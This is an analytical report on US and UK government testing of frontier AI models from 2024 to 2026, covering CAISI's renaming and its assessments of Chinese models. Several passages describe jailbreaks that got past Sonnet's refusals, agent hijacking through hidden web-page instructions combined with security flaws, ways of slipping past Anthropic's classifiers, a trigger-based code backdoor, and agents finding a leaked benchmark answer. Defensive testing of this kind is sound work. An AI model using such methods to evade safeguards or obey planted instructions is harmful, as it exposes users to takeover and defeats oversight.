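These results describe the leading models of late 2024, and newer models are far more capable. On Cybench, o1 solved none of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI now tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In May 2026, it reported that this length had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

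The British measure and Cybench's competition times use different scales, so one cannot extrapolate directly from the 75 minutes. As an illustration, though, a doubling every six months would make the tasks about seven times as long between December 2024 and May 2026. Testers in 2024 could reasonably treat a hacking test as a check for early signs of danger, but the same tasks would now be too easy to show much about a new frontier model.

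### How well Sonnet's safeguards held

The most worrying results in the Sonnet report came from the safeguard tests. The American institute sent the model harmful requests about cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs, first directly and then with several known jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around refusals. Sonnet gave an unhelpful answer to 98% of the direct requests. With each of the four jailbreaks in the detailed results, at least half of its answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness.

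UK AISI reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. A method it had prepared for the previous Sonnet worked on the new one without changes. The institute judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes said their findings were consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

A high helpfulness score does not prove that an answer would work in practice. The institute's grader was a language model, the helpful-only Sonnet, which staff had adjusted until its scores resembled their own on 50 examples. It matched the staff's score exactly on 32 of them and came within one point on 47. Agreement could be lower on new answers, since staff had adjusted the grader using these same examples. Staff had also scored the examples by intuition, without a written standard.

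The tests covered only the safeguards built into the model, not other measures a company can take, such as watching for suspicious accounts and closing them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* cautioned that the results alone could not determine the model's risks.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The concern about safeguards is well founded, since two government teams got past them with mostly public methods. The biology results are weaker grounds for alarm, because Sonnet exceeded the human experts on only one of five question sets, and the institute had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of weapons. The institute said that studies of people doing real laboratory work would give better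 evidence of what a model adds.

### Whether the tests changed either release

No public evidence shows that either company changed its model or moved its launch because of these tests. NIST's summaries of the Sonnet and o1 tests do not mention any fixes or delays.

The companies' documents add little. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the two institutes tested Sonnet before deployment and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed it separately. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the two governments' tests of "a version" of o1 but states that it does not include them, so it gives none of their findings.

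This silence doesn't prove that nothing changed. Anthropic could have fixed a weakness without announcing it, and the institutes said they had tested a pre-deployment version and that a later one might behave differently. OpenAI added safeguards to o1 after supplying the early version, but it had already planned to, so this isn't evidence that it responded to the tests.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a launch was delayed, because neither company appears to have published its original planned date. One passage in the Sonnet report gives the release date as October 10 instead of October 22. This is probably a typing error, since the same sentence includes the model's version number, which ends in 20241022, and the report's introduction gives the correct date.

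Even the safeguard finding may have put little pressure on Anthropic to wait. The June version of Sonnet was already public and had much the same weakness, as did other companies' models. Delaying the new version by a few weeks would have kept another vulnerable model off the market but left the existing ones available. Anthropic would also have struggled to fix the weakness in the time available, because no developer had a reliable defence against jailbreaks.

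The tests also had no pass mark. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their results should not be taken as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they repeated the warning for o1. The warning was fair, because the tests were short and covered only a few domains. It also meant that Anthropic and OpenAI could not have inferred from any score, however bad, that the government thought they should delay a release.

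UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Two people with knowledge of an earlier test, of Google's Gemini Ultra, told TIME that it had found no significant new risks.

A later case suggests that voluntary testing can lead to fixes when testers find specific enough problems. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025.

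## The change of administration and the June 2025 renaming

The institute published its report on o1 a month before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other actions of the previous administration, on subjects ranging from oil leasing to prescription drug prices. The text gives no specific reason for including the AI order.

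### What the revocation ended

The Commerce Department was no longer under orders to make developers report on their largest training runs or to finish the permanent reporting rule, which was still only a proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) said the revoked framework had required companies to share safety data with the government. The order did include that requirement, but apart from the January 2024 survey, the reporting duty seems to have ended before it took effect.

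Trump dropped Biden's instructions but kept the powers they relied on. The Defense Production Act did not change, so he or a later president could order another survey. In March he told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama had declared in 2015, remained in effect. Biden had used emergency powers of this kind to request rules on the foreign customers of American cloud providers.

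The institute continued after the order was revoked. The order had assigned tasks to NIST but had not mentioned an AI safety institute. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing, was not among the 78 rescinded actions. But Trump told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. No decision on the AI memorandum appears to have become public before the institute changed its name.

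*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) is the text of a second order, number 14179, which Trump signed on January 23. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Three of the president's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever might obstruct that aim. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days, until July 22, to write an action plan. The order did not mention the institute, but its staff had to wait while officials reviewed their past work and wrote the plan.

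### A departing director and the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly left on February 5, a year after her appointment as director. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear, though Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that its future was "bright". Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that neither the institute nor NIST now had a permanent head.

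The following week about 100 countries met in Paris for the latest in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration cancelled trips by the institute's staff and other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. Because the cancellations also affected other officials in both departments, they are weak evidence of hostility to the institute in particular.

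The administration's conduct in Paris is better evidence of what it wanted. Vance attacked the European Union's "excessive regulation" of AI, and the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI supported by more than 60 governments, including China's, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

Britain did not sign either. Days later, its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and disinformation, Meyer reported. Labour had been in office since July 2024, so the move away from the word "safety" was not only a result of the American election. UK AISI continued to test unreleased models, including GPT-5 later that year.

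### Fewer dismissals than expected

On February 19, news outlets reported that NIST would soon dismiss its probationary employees, who are usually in their first year of a federal job. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to roughly 500 of NIST's 3,400 staff could lose their jobs, though officials had not settled the final scope. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) already described it as "gutted".

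Several advocacy groups protested. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Others said the reported plan seemed inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, he had said that NIST's scientists "understand AI technology". He wanted a light-touch approach to AI based on standards, like the existing US approach to cybersecurity.

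The dismissals came on March 3 and were much smaller. NIST let 73 probationary employees go, about 2% of its workforce, and 42 of them worked in the offices that ran the CHIPS Act subsidies for semiconductor factories. Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff lost their jobs, so the institute's engineers and scientists seem to have kept theirs, although some of its policy or administrative staff could have been among the other 31. NIST doesn't appear to have published headcounts for the institute from before and after the dismissals.

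Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that a federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to fire people. The ruling named other agencies but not NIST, and the personnel office had revised its guidance to clarify that it did not require dismissals. One dismissed NIST employee complained that the agency apparently thought the ruling did not apply to it.

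### New wording for the consortium

In early March NIST also sent members of the institute's consortium a revised cooperative research and development agreement. The earlier version listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST sought in members. In the new version, NIST removed these terms and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report. NIST also removed mention of tools for tracing where content came from or labelling AI-generated images and text.

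NIST probably copied the new phrases in the contract from the president's order of January 23, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" and for policy that would promote "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness".

It is harder to tell how much this changed the members' research. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to AI safety from their objectives. EMEA Tribune's account is narrower and concerns the skills NIST listed in the agreement. A university team studying how to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas could presumably have continued and called its work security research. The revision also applied to organizations only as consortium members, and neither account suggests that NIST amended its separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

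The consortium kept "safety" in its own name for another year. When NIST relaunched it under a new name in May 2026, FedScoop observed that its membership had grown from about 200 to about 280 but that outsiders could not tell what it had been doing. NIST asked existing members to sign another amendment and restarted a task group on chemical and biological security.

### Lutnick's statement and the earlier mission

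On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six functions for the center. Comparing these with the White House memorandum of October 2024, the fullest earlier description of the institute's duties, shows how much of the job stayed the same.

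| Function | October 2024 memorandum | June 2025 statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main federal contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Main federal contact for testing and joint research | Kept, but with no mention of release |
| Testing | Lead voluntary, unclassified safety tests before release | Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations | Kept |
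| Risks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, models acting on their own, and threats to civil rights and privacy | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Advice to developers on safety, security and social harms such as impersonation | Guidelines on security and help with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Reports | Yearly report to the president on test results and repairs | None mentioned | Dropped |
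| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' models, their weaknesses and their spread | Added |
| Foreign rules | No separate task | Resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad | Added |

The center also stayed within NIST. The agency repeated this to its advisory committee in slides a week after the announcement (NIST, 2025). The slides list acting officials in seven senior posts, including director, chief counsel and chief financial officer.

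Some of Lutnick's text seems to come directly from Biden's memorandum. Both call the body the "primary" government "point of contact" and assign it to make testing easier to arrange and to lead unclassified work. Both also list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, in that order, as examples of risk. Lutnick's list ends there, while the memorandum's continues with "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act on its own.

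That omission may matter less than it seems, because Lutnick wrote "such as", which leaves room for other risks that testers can demonstrate. UK AISI's Avoid Shutdown tasks had already produced results that were demonstrable in the ordinary sense. Still, a manager with a small staff could more easily justify a hacking test, which the secretary had asked for by name, than a test of a model's independence.

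The phrase "pre-deployment" also disappeared. A voluntary agreement could still provide for tests before release, but the center could now do everything on Lutnick's list by testing only models already on sale. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders had to wait for a company to mention whether the center would get early access to its next model.

The work on foreign models was the largest addition. The center was to look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. For example, a model might write sound code for most customers but insert a weakness whenever a prompt names a certain defence contractor. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because the testers would have to guess the name.

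The center had no legal powers, but it did not need them for this part of its job. Several leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the center could test them on its own computers without permission, which it could not do with unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The duty to resist foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with testing. If the center found that an American model gave useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, a European regulator could cite the finding to justify the kind of stricter rules the center was supposed to argue against. This conflict did not arise in the same way under Raimondo, when the institute spent its time abroad building a network of similar institutes.

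Lutnick's remarks were harsher than the list. He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had never issued a binding standard or censored anything, and its tests had no pass mark. In his next sentence, he promised that commercial systems would remain secure by the country's national security standards. The following day, Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory."

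A press release also has less authority than a presidential memorandum. Unless Trump had rescinded Biden's memorandum, its instructions that were missing from Lutnick's list, such as the yearly report to the president, may formally have remained in force. In practice, the center's staff worked for Lutnick and could expect him to judge them by his list.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

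Lutnick did not mention the two August 2024 agreements in his statement. He said the center would "establish" voluntary agreements, which could have meant adding new ones, replacing the old ones or both. Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have announced in June that the existing agreements had ended or been rewritten.

The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic most likely continued after the renaming. CAISI was the same office in the same agency, and an office does not usually lose its agreements when its name changes. In September 2025 both companies published accounts of recent work with CAISI, so at least the cooperation had survived. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms had stayed the same or whether either company had begun to share less.

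### A new name or a new purpose

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes its president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In February, Carson had called the expected cuts at NIST a gift to China. He now pointed to the center's work on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities, and his group noted that the administration's budget proposal maintained funding for AI research. Carson said Congress still had to give the center enough money and authority.

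The best evidence for Carson's view is the text that Lutnick kept from the memorandum. If the administration had wanted to end government testing, it could have closed the institute without asking Congress. Instead, Lutnick kept the institute as the companies' main contact and told it to make more agreements. The institute had also done most of its published testing on the risks that remained on his list. Neither the Sonnet report nor the o1 report included a test for discrimination or threats to privacy.

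On June 4, Carvao accepted that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to standards, but he thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, he argued that the new name was "no accident" and marked a turn from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competition.

The two administrations described the office's purpose in very different terms. When the institute published its strategy in May 2024, the Commerce Department said that "safety fosters innovation" and made it a core principle that useful AI depends on safety. Lutnick spoke of freeing innovators from standards. He also gave the center work unrelated to whether a model is dangerous, such as tracking how widely people use foreign AI and securing American "dominance" of international standards. Any time staff spend on this work reduces the time they have for testing.

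Carvao seems right about the priorities, though he makes the earlier institute sound more accountable than it was. It kept its agreements secret and had no duty to publish its findings. Carson's reading is more accurate for the testing itself, which depended on the companies' consent both before and after June 2025.

### What the Action Plan asked of the center

The White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January, under the title *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. It consists of recommended actions for federal agencies, and it gave the center a much more detailed list of work than Lutnick had:

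- The center would lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers. Agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons would help.
- With the national security agencies, it would examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other weaknesses, especially where American infrastructure might use them.
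- It would study how far Chinese frontier models repeated the Communist Party's positions or censored answers, and would publish its evaluations where appropriate.
- Together with the rest of NIST, it would write guidance to help federal agencies test AI systems for themselves. It would also bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
- It would join a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, on understanding how models work inside, keeping them under control and making them harder to attack.
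- It would help the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI security threats.

The DARPA programme restored some of what Lutnick's list had left out. Research on control includes work on how to keep a capable system from doing harm when people aren't sure they can trust it, which is close to the "system autonomy" of Biden's memorandum. The plan also covered more kinds of weapons than Lutnick's examples, and it made recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for agencies, five months after NIST's staff had expected mass dismissals.

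The plan could not appropriate money or create new legal powers, so tests of American frontier models still depended on partnership with their developers. It told the center to publish its findings about the politics of Chinese models but gave no such instruction for findings about the dangers of American ones. The public might therefore learn how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about Taiwan, but not that an American one had helped a tester plan an attack on a water plant.

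According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary risk framework. Under the plan, federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers who ensured that their systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan did not make taking part in the center's safety tests a condition of sale, so a company could refuse to give the center an unreleased model and still sell that model to the government.

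## What the center tested under its new name, mid-2025 to mid-2026

In July 2025, the month the White House published its Action Plan, the center's staff were looking for ways to break into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that visits websites and operates a computer for its user. They could study it before launch only because OpenAI gave them early access. From September, the center also published assessments of Chinese models. Nearly all of these were open-weight, so the center could download them without asking the developers for access.

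### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The main account of the July test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), a company post dated September 12. OpenAI gave the center early access to the product, which helped the testers understand its design before they attacked the released version. They found two traditional security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences.

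They got around those defences with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a web page about cheap flights might contain an instruction to open a certain file. By combining a hijacking attack with the two flaws, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. The testers reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

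This is much better evidence that government testing leads to fixes than anything in the public record of the 2024 tests of Sonnet and o1. But the center found the flaws in a product that customers could already use, so the fix probably came after launch. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else had exploited the flaws, or how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on.

### Attacks on the companies' filters

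Anthropic published its own account the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. The center and UK AISI tested several versions of the system on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards.

The testers had far more access than the 2024 reports describe. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. They also received design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The scores are a large advantage because a tester who rewords a request and sees the score fall knows that the change helped, while a criminal usually learns only whether they got an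 answer.

The testers found that false claims about earlier human review could fool the early classifiers, and that disguised or broken-up text could slip past them. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The company patched some other weaknesses but gives no dates for any repair. At the time of the post, it was still working on defences against the testers' latest jailbreak. Such repairs can easily take more than a day, because a filter that misjudges disguised text may need new training, and a stricter filter may start to block harmless questions.

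Anthropic mostly credits "government red-teamers" as a group, so outsiders can't tell which discoveries were the center's. OpenAI is clearer about who did what. UK AISI, not the center, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. It had access to unreleased prototypes, models that did not refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

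UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CEPA wrote that OpenAI had fixed all of them before it released GPT-5, but OpenAI's own account describes several kinds of repair that followed the reports without confirming that every one was complete by launch. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. A year earlier, UK AISI had got past Sonnet's safeguards with an old method it did not need to change.

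Neither government published its own findings from this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) has three paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

Five days after its brief notice about OpenAI and Anthropic, the center published a long report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the report as the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with American frontier models.

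The center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, these included public tests and private ones that the center had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

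In December the center published scores for the same models and for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This table comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and leaves out GPT-5-mini, which NIST did not list, and the two older DeepSeek models.

| Benchmark, score in % | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
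| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
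| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 by itself beat V3.1 on all eight tests, so the American lead did not depend on picking a different winner for each one. But the size of the lead varied widely. A company that wanted a model to answer general questions would hardly have noticed the difference between 89.8% and 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, though one looking for security flaws would have noticed the gap on Cybench.

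The center also found that an American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, could do similar work to DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average across 13 performance benchmarks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The center tried to hijack agents in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

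The political test used questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The center also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

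### From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3

The center published four more assessments of Chinese models by the end of July 2026.

| Model | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agent tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
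| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |

NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems a little ungenerous, since the model gained nearly 14 points on CVE-Bench and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, though it gained nothing on Cybench. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the center asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Few people had downloaded the model, so its influence was probably small.

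For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the center combined its benchmarks into a single measure of ability. It used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The center runs many models on many tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures. It converts each ability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

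NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) scores V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was close in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months, because they put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the center's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of two science tests. It did much worse on hacking challenges (32% against 46%), on abstract puzzles (46% against 63%) and on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language (44% against 60%). The eight-month estimate rests on a single measure of ability that averages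 these strengths and weaknesses, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do at mathematics, where it was nearly level with the best.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likens its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. But newer American models were far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

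GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than the DeepSeek models of 2025 had seemed to be. The center chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. When an automated system devised new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of the center's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

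These refusals offer limited protection because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it until it stops refusing. The center's tests that used only jailbreaks therefore show the minimum a determined user could get from the model.

The center tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and a few days before the company planned to release the model's weights. The testers could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the company was hosting the model.

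In the most realistic test, models had to work through a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six fewer than Kimi K3. Because no staff were watching the network for intruders, these results show what a model might do to a small, badly defended company rather than a bank with a security team. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

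The same model can score differently in separate assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this comparison, up from 21% two weeks earlier, although nobody had announced a new version of the model. The most likely reason is a change in the test software or settings.

### How fair the comparisons were

Some critics thought the center had set out to make DeepSeek look dangerous. Hartford, who develops open models, pointed out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the 2025 report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He accused NIST of turning "open science into a security scare".

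He was right to draw the distinction. The hijacking tests showed that strangers could turn DeepSeek's models against their users, but not that DeepSeek had planted anything in them. Lutnick's talk of adversaries and dangerous foreign AI made the two easy to confuse. Still, a business would have good reason to avoid an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, even if its developer were honest.

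The choice of American models also affected the result. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with the center, so the results may not hold for American developers in general. NIST's main comparison was between DeepSeek's open-weight models and the best American model, open-weight or not. Gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model among the four. V3.1, a much larger model, beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table above and lost only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted to run a downloaded model on its own computers would have cared more about this comparison than the one with GPT-5.

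The GLM-5.2 assessment raises a subtler problem with comparing models, because a developer that runs a model as a service can add filters around it, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. The center switched these filters off in the American models for the capability tests, so that refusals would not lower their scores, and on for the safeguard tests, because the public uses those models with filters. It ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters for both, as a company would if it downloaded the model and added nothing.

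Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they mean that, at least in hacking, no ordinary customer can buy an American system that is both as capable and as well protected as the results suggest. The center also did not test Z.ai's online service, which might add other protections, so its findings on safeguards are more useful to a company hosting its own copy of GLM-5.2 than to someone using the model through Z.ai's website.

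There is less reason to suspect that the center chose its benchmarks to suit the conclusion. NIST said it had committed to the full set for V4 Pro before seeing the results. Two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, use tasks that are not public, so it is much less likely that any developer had trained a model on the answers, but outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check the scores.

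NIST later acknowledged that agents had found the answer to one challenge in the Cybench benchmark in a configuration file that the center's staff had accidentally left accessible. It is unclear whether this affected the scores in the 2025 comparison, but one answer out of 40 could not account for GPT-5's lead of more than 30 points.

The center also published results that did not help the administration's case. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed its conclusion on cost from seven months earlier. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after the center excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. When the center tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics,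 it used the instructions Z.ai recommended. Without them, the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. Publishing the DeepSeek result and using Z.ai's instructions both suggest that the center was not trying to make Chinese models look bad.

The best outside check on the center's estimates is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The center estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, which is at the lower end of the British range. Its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro also covers mathematics, science and other subjects, so it does not conflict with the British figure.

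UK AISI, a close partner of the center, compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Its separate tests still support the center's broad finding that the best Chinese open-weight models were months behind the frontier. They also make Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" look less reassuring by mid-2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported UK AISI's warning that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If a closed American model can first break into a certain kind of system in January, a downloadable model with removable safeguards may do the same by summer.

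### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

Tests that developers haven't seen are expensive to write, particularly in subjects that need specialists. In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the center announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation tools for government and business. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026.

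According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, such as asking for a nerve gas recipe, which a model can easily recognise. DualChem uses realistic questions, such as how to make a particular molecule, where the same procedure could help a drug company or a poisoner.

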